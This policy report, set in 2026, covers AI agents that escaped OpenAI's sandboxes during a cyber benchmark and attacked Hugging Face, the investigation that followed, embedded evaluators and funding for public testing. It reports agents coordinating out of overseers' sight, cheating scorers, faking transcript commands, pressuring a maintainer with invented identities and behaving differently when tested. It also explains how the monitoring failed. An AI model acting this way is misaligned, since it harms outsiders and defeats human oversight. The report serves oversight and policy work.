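The companies that build the largest models have the compute, the unreleased models and the staff that public testers lack. They also run some of the most dangerous tests. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to host embedded evaluators.

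### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox without direct internet access, and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

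Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

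METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They had found a way to produce the right flags by cheating, but inferred from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

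According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. When AISI's own agents went out of bounds later that month, AISI similarly found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its limits. Faulty tasks can't fully explain the misbehavior, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. But an impossible task, which only spoils a score in most tests, can make a test of a capable agent dangerous.

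### Isolation, monitoring and a fast halt

Cutting off direct internet access did not contain OpenAI's agents, because their sandboxes still shared an internal service that was connected to the internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access because real attackers have it and agents need to download tools. The agent that tried to plant malicious code in a public project used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Testers therefore have to choose between a sealed environment, which may understate what an agent can do, and a realistic one, which puts outsiders at risk. AISI is now building network controls meant to keep tests realistic while limiting what an agent can reach. Its staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

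Monitoring failed more badly than isolation. In late May, during training, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or how much the agents were communicating. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and let testing resume. The agents had a new board by July 8, but OpenAI's security alert did not come until July 19, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

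AISI noticed its own incident about three days after the behaviour began. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

OpenAI can now stop its agents faster than that. In August it promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power to monitor agents' written reasoning. A research model still gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its frontier training now has no live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

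A 35-second halt would have made little difference in July, when 11 days passed between the new message board's appearance and the alert. A person or program has to detect the problem first. People can't keep up with a thousand agents whose transcripts often run to many millions of tokens each, so a testbed would need other models to monitor them, and would have to pay for both the monitors' and the agents' tokens.

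The testers also need to keep a copy of each transcript where the agent can't alter it, because they rely on transcripts to find cheating and faulty graders. Some of the July agents learned to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. These were all small, obvious trials of the trick, and METR saw no agent use it to hide anything important.

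A public testbed would need the same protections before it could run realistic tests of agents this capable. Monitoring would be easier than it was for OpenAI, because the thousand or so runs of a METR evaluation are simpler to watch than tens of thousands at once. But a testbed would probably have fewer security staff, and a network shared with other users would give an escaped agent more places to go. The EU's AI Factories, for example, run on supercomputers that many researchers use.

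### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the attack on its premises. On July 29 they agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
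6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the benchmark contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which may be the most useful thing for other developers to know.

The investigators originally had two days and began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. To estimate how much was still missing, they tried to trace each of 100 random messages to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The additional data led them to expand and revise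 the report substantially.

They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. That is ten times the cost of HAL's first 21,730 runs, and more than half of what the US government's testing centre could spend on computing in a year under IFP's cost model. OpenAI also raised their rate limit to 400 million tokens a minute, which equals the token budgets of eight of AISI's largest cyber runs. Few public testers could have paid for this, and an ordinary customer would have struggled to get that rate limit at any price.

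The investigators spent the credits on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts. Sol had itself played a minor role in the attack. METR's stated worry is that the agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that were hard to check.

The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

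OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, the company removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

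Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe this as the only external investigation of the incident. They add that California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law's narrow definition of a critical incident leaves out what models do during evaluations. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The comparison fits in one respect, since an airline can't choose which questions a crash investigator asks. The EU AI Office, which is now asking OpenAI about the incident, has some of that power to choose its own questions.

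### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A tester who saw only finished products would never have had access to the research model behind most of the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in the paper's conclusion, since it became an embedded evaluator at OpenAI seven weeks later. But OpenAI's own timeline supports the conclusion, as the first message from one agent to others dates from May 12, in the middle of a training run.

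Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason. The company can't publish everything that matters to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but evaluators can examine the private evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

The table compares the July investigation with three of the longer arrangements that followed.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Subject | Publication |
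|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Seven questions about the attack | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their training or controls | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
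| Transluce at OpenAI | Part of its team, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Same as for Apollo |

METR's team at Anthropic has company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting company Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

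OpenAI announced its four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Between them, they will examine OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. The rules also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

Apollo Research will look at whether training rewards models for undermining control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a monitor could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, checking how well OpenAI's tests capture deception,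 manipulation and reward hacking, where a model finds an unintended way to score well.

The arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

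The restriction on conversations matters because evaluators usually learn where to look by talking to people who already suspect a problem. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled the July 4 failure did not know about it. An outsider with a list of approved contacts could easily have missed that team.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He also notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a pledge to the White House and does not mention Altman's stronger promise.

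Donations can evidently replace fees from the companies. METR charges them nothing, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, seven times the US testing centre's annual allocation, though donors may pay it over several years. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A fee does not always create dependence. Accenture is so large that one contract would hardly affect its income, but the same amount could be most of a small nonprofit's budget.

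Two METR reports from November show how publication has worked at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this partial disagreement.

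METR's accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The study includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. The missing detail is more important because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

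### What access can replace, and what it can't

Companies and evaluators usually argue about access, but an auditor also needs data and computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested how far one can make up for a shortage of another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe got a certain number of the target model's answers and a certain view of its inner workings, and had to judge something about the model. The researchers then varied three resources:

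- **Access** started with only the model's output. The next level added its numerical confidence, and later levels added its hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the one closest to the output. A hidden layer is an intermediate stage of the model's calculation.
- **Data** was the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Compute** was the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the probe.

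They trained a probe 64 times for each combination and looked for combinations that gave equally good audits. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, the two resources can replace each other.

| Audit task | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries | 500 to 200,000 |
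| Detecting substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detecting lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,186 to 30,000 |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, such as men and women applying for a loan:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

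More queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an outside auditor who can send enough queries has little need to see the model's internals.

The second task imitates a dishonest developer. The auditor sends a question, and the developer returns the model's answer to a different question, chosen so that the answer looks plausible. The researchers scored the probes by the chance that they would rank a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

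When the probes had only the model's final prediction, they scored about 0.5, regardless of probe size or the number of queries. Access to the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but mainly when the auditor could also see inside the model.

For lies, the researchers used the open-weight models Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to be honest or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model normally judged that statement correctly.

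| Transcripts | Hidden layers visible | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

One hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than thirty times as much data did. Further layers added 0.01 or less each. This could be useful in negotiations, because a company that refuses to hand over its weights might agree to reveal one layer. But the trade-off between layers and data differs between models. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers, and deeper layers kept helping.

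The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so they would rank an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie about one time in three. In one of the new settings, the model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it normally gave, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often made these results slightly worse, possibly because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor with excellent access and a good score on known examples could still miss other kinds of deception that are important to catch.

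"Compute" in this study has little to do with the resources needed to test agents. The largest probe for language models had 30,000 parameters, just over a millionth as many as the smallest model it audited. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the lie detection score by at most 0.035. This doesn't contradict AISI's finding that agents solve more tasks with larger token budgets, because Goyal and colleagues never let a model work for hours on a task.

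Longer runs would also make extra data more expensive relative to access. In the lie experiment, each extra transcript is one short reply, but an extra run on AISI's short cyber tasks costs about $10. If the same trade-off held for those tasks, which nobody has tested, replacing access to one hidden layer with 2,900 more runs would cost $29,000 and still give a slightly worse result. Access would then be worth more to a public tester with a small budget than the experiment suggests.

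### When a model recognises a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. Extra runs can't solve this problem, and it may be where access matters most. Apollo lists it as another reason why testing a finished model from outside is not enough.

Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it does not recognise as tests. A tester will measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, which is ten times too low. Running a million tests will make the measurement very precise but will not correct this error.

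The agents in the July incident knew they were in an evaluation. They discussed the scorer constantly and attacked Hugging Face anyway. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. A model may behave better in a test because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. A tester who only counts failures can't tell which of these is happening, or whether the count is too high or too low.

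An agent's written reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it recognised the rules it was breaking. In July, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against solving its task. Its commands alone would have shown only that it broke the rules. Evaluators with access to a company's own use of a model can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo's plan for OpenAI covers both settings.

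Neither method is certain to work. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and the lie detection results suggest that a probe trained on one kind of recognition could miss another. Still, an embedded evaluator can look for signs of recognition. A public tester with black-box access can make its tasks more realistic, but it has no direct way to find out whether the model recognised them as tests.

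### The price of borrowed infrastructure

The investigation of the July attack is the best argument for using a company's own infrastructure. Three people worked on site for six days, with computing worth $400,000 and data that no outside testbed could have produced, and published a detailed account within seven weeks of the attack. To repeat this independently, a government would have needed the model, the server records and a copy of OpenAI's research network.

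But OpenAI decided which questions they could ask and whether they could come back. Its embedded assessors also work within agreed limits, for periods as short as six weeks. A company that dislikes a finding can decline to renew an agreement, and METR's remarks about its drafting show that this possibility can affect an evaluator even without a threat.

The field is also very small. METR is working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI intends to have METR review AISI's July incident. A mistake in METR's methods could therefore affect what the public knows about two of the largest AI companies and one of the main public testers. METR's security matters too, because companies may, with some justification, cite security incidents as a reason to restrict access. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they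 reached nothing sensitive.

Results from inside a company are also hard to reproduce. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's study of the company's research, because most of the key evidence is secret. A public testbed gives evaluators less information, but its operators can publish their method, run the same test on every company's model and run it again next year.

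The lie detection experiment suggests one way to combine embedded evaluation with public testing. Embedded evaluators could find out which behaviour an outside test misses, and public testers could then add data or request one specific kind of access to make up for it. Questions like the fairness gap can be studied without embedded evaluators. Where access is essential, the main weakness is that the company can withdraw it, so a draft bill in the US Congress would give government evaluators a legal right to work inside the companies.

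## Proposals to build and pay for testing capacity

The draft bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies is one of several American proposals to give public testers more money, stronger rights of access, or both. Most offer only one, and some create new duties without funding them.

### Testbeds and laboratories

Huang (2022) proposed an early design in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, a paper for a joint programme of the Federation of American Scientists and IFP. NIST would test the AI systems that federal agencies buy to serve the public, such as software that finds people who qualify for benefits. An agency would submit each system with a description of its purpose, its training data and the people it affects. A team of engineers, lawyers and social scientists would choose tests to suit the system, then issue a report card covering its results, its likely failures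 and how the agency should monitor it.

Tailored tests make sense for such varied systems, but they take more staff time than a standard set, and Huang gives no budget. An agency that buys a product built on a closed model could fill in only part of the description, because developers keep most details of their training data secret.

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* would have NIST and the Energy Department build pilot testbeds to develop standards for evaluating AI that federal agencies use. It would require the Commerce and Energy Departments to sign an agreement giving NIST access to Energy's staff and facilities, which include some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Those supercomputers could solve the hardware problem for open-weight models, as the AI Factories could in Europe.

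But the bill authorises no money, and its timetable is barely workable. The departments have 180 days to sign the agreement, then 90 days to appoint a working group, which has a year to write a strategy. If each step took as long as the bill allows, the strategy would be ready 635 days after enactment. NIST must develop testbeds in line with that strategy within two years of enactment, which would leave it about 95 days. A Senate committee approved an earlier version, which the advocacy group Encode describes as a seven-year programme in the Energy Department's national laboratories. FYI's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act* (2025) lists no action on the current version since its introduction in May 2025.

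Another bill would have the Energy Department start evaluating the largest models within 90 days, sometimes with classified tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Scale AI and the US centre took 20 months to release their first benchmark, so the department would have to rely on existing tests at first.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a larger institution, a federally funded research and development centre sponsored by the Commerce Department. A university or nonprofit runs such a centre under a long-term government contract, as Caltech does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. These centres can pay more than federal agencies. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government employees, and senior researchers earn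 five times the cap or more. The laboratory would develop ways to measure AI models, test new ones and check foreign models for security flaws. The existing US centre would oversee its work.

A small version with dozens of staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is roughly $186,000 per employee, little more than half what IFP allows for a technical employee in government. A laboratory of that size would probably cost much more than $130 million if it paid AI researchers competitively.

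New centres of this kind take about 12 to 18 months to set up. They don't need AI developers' money, but they depend on a sponsor, and their agreement with it must be renewed at least every five years. The Commerce Department also promotes exports of American AI, and the proposal gives the laboratory a part in that work, so the laboratory would both look for faults in American models and help sell them abroad.

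### A legal basis for the US centre

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the US centre into law. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, although the centre's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law. The centre could pay up to 15 experts more than the ordinary federal scale allows, but no more than the Vice President's salary. The bill has no separate provision for computing.

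Companies would still choose whether to give access to their closed models. The centre could not publish information from a company without its consent, and no government body could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These terms would give companies less reason to fear cooperating. But if a developer's own records showed a serious danger, officials would need other evidence to act on it. The bill also lets the director decide whether to publish test results, so it would not prevent the kind of political pressure that members of Congress have complained about.

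According to Roll Call, when the House science committee approved the bill in June, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

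### Private auditors and a new regulator

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private auditors instead of a public testbed. Under the July 2026 text, the outside checks depend on a company's size over the previous three years.

| Company | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework |
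| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuous assessment by a licensed auditor, with a report at least every six months |

Licensed auditors would have a right of access to the staff, systems and unredacted records they need, a right that METR did not have when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Their work would also cover models that a company uses only internally. They would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, and would have to describe any important limits on their access. But they would mainly judge a company's framework, governance and safeguards, and the bill leaves the question of whether they must run their own tests to later regulations.

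Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors and have 180 days to write the rules. Its sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, and it went to several House committees (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office exists only through one line in the bill's definitions, with no appropriation and no special hiring powers. The bill does not mention the US centre. A June draft called the Great American AI Act would have given the centre $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre would have certified the auditors.

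By early December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and there were two competing proposals. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a shortage of government testers could delay every such release. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would place evaluators inside companies, would take 18 months to start.

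Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licensing, more evaluators could start work quickly, but companies could also choose unqualified ones.

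None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

| Proposal | What it would build | Who would control it | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's testbed | Tests of AI that federal agencies buy | NIST | No figure |
| TEST AI Act | Pilot testbeds for developing standards | NIST and the Energy Department | None authorised |
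| National AI Laboratory | A research centre outside the civil service | A contractor that Commerce sponsors | From a few tens of millions of dollars a year |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A legal basis for the US centre | Commerce | $20 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A system of licensed auditors | A new Commerce office | Companies pay the auditors; none authorised for the office |

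### What $84 million would buy

IFP's estimate for the US centre is the most detailed of the budgets and has two versions. With $26 million a year, a "limited" centre could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. An "equipped" centre would cost up to $84 million. The table breaks down the larger figure. IFP gives the first four amounts and the total, and the rest are calculated from its percentages.

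| Item | Cost | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support | about $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overheads (10% of the above) | about $6.5 million | |
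| Contracts and grants (10% of everything above) | about $7.1 million | |
| Computing (8% of the same sum) | about $5.7 million | |
| Total | $84 million | about 185 |

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the centre's present staff at 20 to 30, so an equipped centre would be at least six times as large. Hiring that many people would be difficult at the salary IFP assumes. IFP budgets $350,000 per person, which is a federal salary of $195,200 multiplied by about 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, reports that the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. Paying that much to the 148 or so people in the first four rows would cost $74 million in salaries alone, more than IFP allows for all staff including benefits. AISI has shown that some experts will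 accept less to work in government, but IFP's plan depends on finding well over a hundred of them.

The America First Policy Institute recommends $50 million to $100 million a year, a range that includes both IFP's figure and Obernolte's $100 million. The agreement is not strong evidence for that amount, because both institutes used AISI as a comparison and Obernolte admitted that he didn't know the right number.

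The computing budget of $5.7 million would pay for many ordinary tests. Running everything in HAL eight times would cost about $320,000, so the centre could do this 17 times a year. Each of these sweeps would cover nine models, for a total of about 150 model evaluations a year. The limited centre would have about $1.8 million for computing, enough for five sweeps.

More demanding tests would use up the money quickly. At about $600,000 per model, the money would cover billion-token runs for only nine models. At HAL's average price, a single test to show that an agent fails less than once in a million runs would use nearly all of it.

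Classified tests also need computers approved for secret data. In 2025, the US military's Central Command acquired 28 accelerators for classified work, and its chief data officer knew of no other part of the Defense Department with as much capacity. If each has 80 GB of memory, the 28 could hold a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, with only 240 GB left for running agents. The America First Policy Institute wants secure data centres with at least 100,000 accelerators, mostly for other government work. Testers could share them, and most evaluations would need far fewer accelerators than that.

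### How long a test lasts

IFP assumes that evaluations "can run for many years before needing major updates". The centre could therefore hire many engineers at the start and later move some of them to other work, such as running the tests.

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Esposito and Zhang cite a similar case, SuperGLUE, an older language test on which models passed human performance within 18 months.

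Replacing tests so often raises their annual cost considerably. A set of tests that costs $5 million to build and lasts five years costs $1 million a year. If it lasts 14 months, it costs about $4.3 million a year, and more if each replacement is harder to write. The centre could not move its 70 test developers to other work, so it would have to hire more people to run the tests or maintain fewer tests.

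Esposito and Zhang also show what happens to scores when nobody replaces worn-out questions. They write a model's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise / B

where B is the combined power of the questions to separate strong models from weak ones. If half of that power disappears, B halves and the random error in the score doubles. Fresh questions restore B, but they do not remove a bias that comes from a faulty grader or the wrong choice of tasks.

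IFP's assumption is more reasonable for some kinds of test. Software that generates new attacks, such as the software the US centre used on GLM-5.2, should stay useful longer than a fixed list of questions. A test can also serve as an alarm. Once a model can complete AISI's simulated network attack, officials know that such attacks are possible, even if every later model can complete it too, although they will soon want to know whether models can attack better-defended networks. Platforms for running tests, such as METR's Hawk, can outlast many sets of tasks.

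Esposito and Zhang recommend that a public or independent body maintain a protected pool of test questions and keep replacing them. The body would publish its procedures but keep the questions secret, because releasing them would help developers train for the test. This work needs permanent staff, so a one-off grant would be a poor way to fund it.

### Taxpayers

Legislatures usually fund public laboratories through annual appropriations. AISI is the main precedent. The America First Policy Institute counts commitments of over $330 million for the British institute, $39 million for Singapore's, $36 million for Canada's and $30 million for the American centre since its founding. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That comparison exaggerates the need, because testing a model costs the same in both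 countries.

Esposito and Zhang make the economic case for public funding by arguing that private test-makers invest too little. Suppose, for illustration, that spending I million dollars on a test creates benefits worth 20√I million dollars. Society gains most at I = 100, where another dollar of spending produces one more dollar of benefit. A company that captures only half the benefit would stop at I = 25, a quarter of the best amount.

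Politicians can also withhold the money or attach conditions. The US centre has supporters in both parties, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)), but Congress gave it no more than $10 million for 2026. IFP suggests ways to fund the centre without going through Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible, and the equipped centre would take about 11% of the flexible part. A Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses typically provides tens of millions a year, and other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre.

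### Fees on developers

Since 1992, the US has charged drug companies a fee to review their products. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.3 million for an application with clinical data. Industry fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs.

At that price, about 20 model releases a year would cover IFP's $84 million. Dividing the cost among companies would also work. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large companies would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development. If five such companies shared the $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million, or about 0.5% of that spending. The July text, however, allows fees only to cover the cost of registering developers, which is presumably a small part of the new office's work.

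The main objection to industry fees is that a regulator may come to serve the companies that fund it. The FDA negotiates with the industry before Congress renews its fees every five years, and companies use these talks to press for faster reviews. An AI tester funded by release fees would also have a financial reason to keep releases coming, and it would receive no fees for testing models that companies use only internally.

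A yearly levy based on spending would avoid both incentives. Congress could set the rate in law and make every large developer pay it, regardless of test results. Companies could still lobby Congress for a lower rate, but they couldn't punish the tester by withdrawing their business. The EU's charges for some checks on finished AI products are a partial precedent.

### Auditors that companies pay

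Private audits would cost taxpayers least and could expand quickly, because each company would pay for its own, as companies already do for financial audits. But an auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to overlook the client's faults, and after the Enron and WorldCom scandals Congress created a board to inspect the auditors. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for almost all of the board's budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. The board oversees far more auditors than AI would need, but its cost shows that company-paid audits still require a well-funded public body.

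Under the FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly audits, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. For the continuous assessments, auditors must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The government can revoke an auditor's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives auditors a reason to report problems, perhaps too many. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors had remained independent.

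Companies would still choose their auditors and could look for a lenient one. The government could prevent this by assigning each company an auditor and billing the company for the audit. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk (ArcaMax). The July text allows on-site review and confidentiality rules, which would partly address that concern.

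A shortage of good methods may be harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that do not yet exist. Licensing auditors before these methods exist could produce many reports that nobody can compare. Public money for developing tests would therefore be useful even if companies paid for all the audits.

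### Donations

The EPIC Act, introduced in the previous Congress and again in this one, would create a NIST Foundation to collect donations and run fellowships and partnerships. The foundation would resemble the nonprofit that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The roughly $71 million that donors recently committed to METR would cover most of IFP's larger budget for one year.

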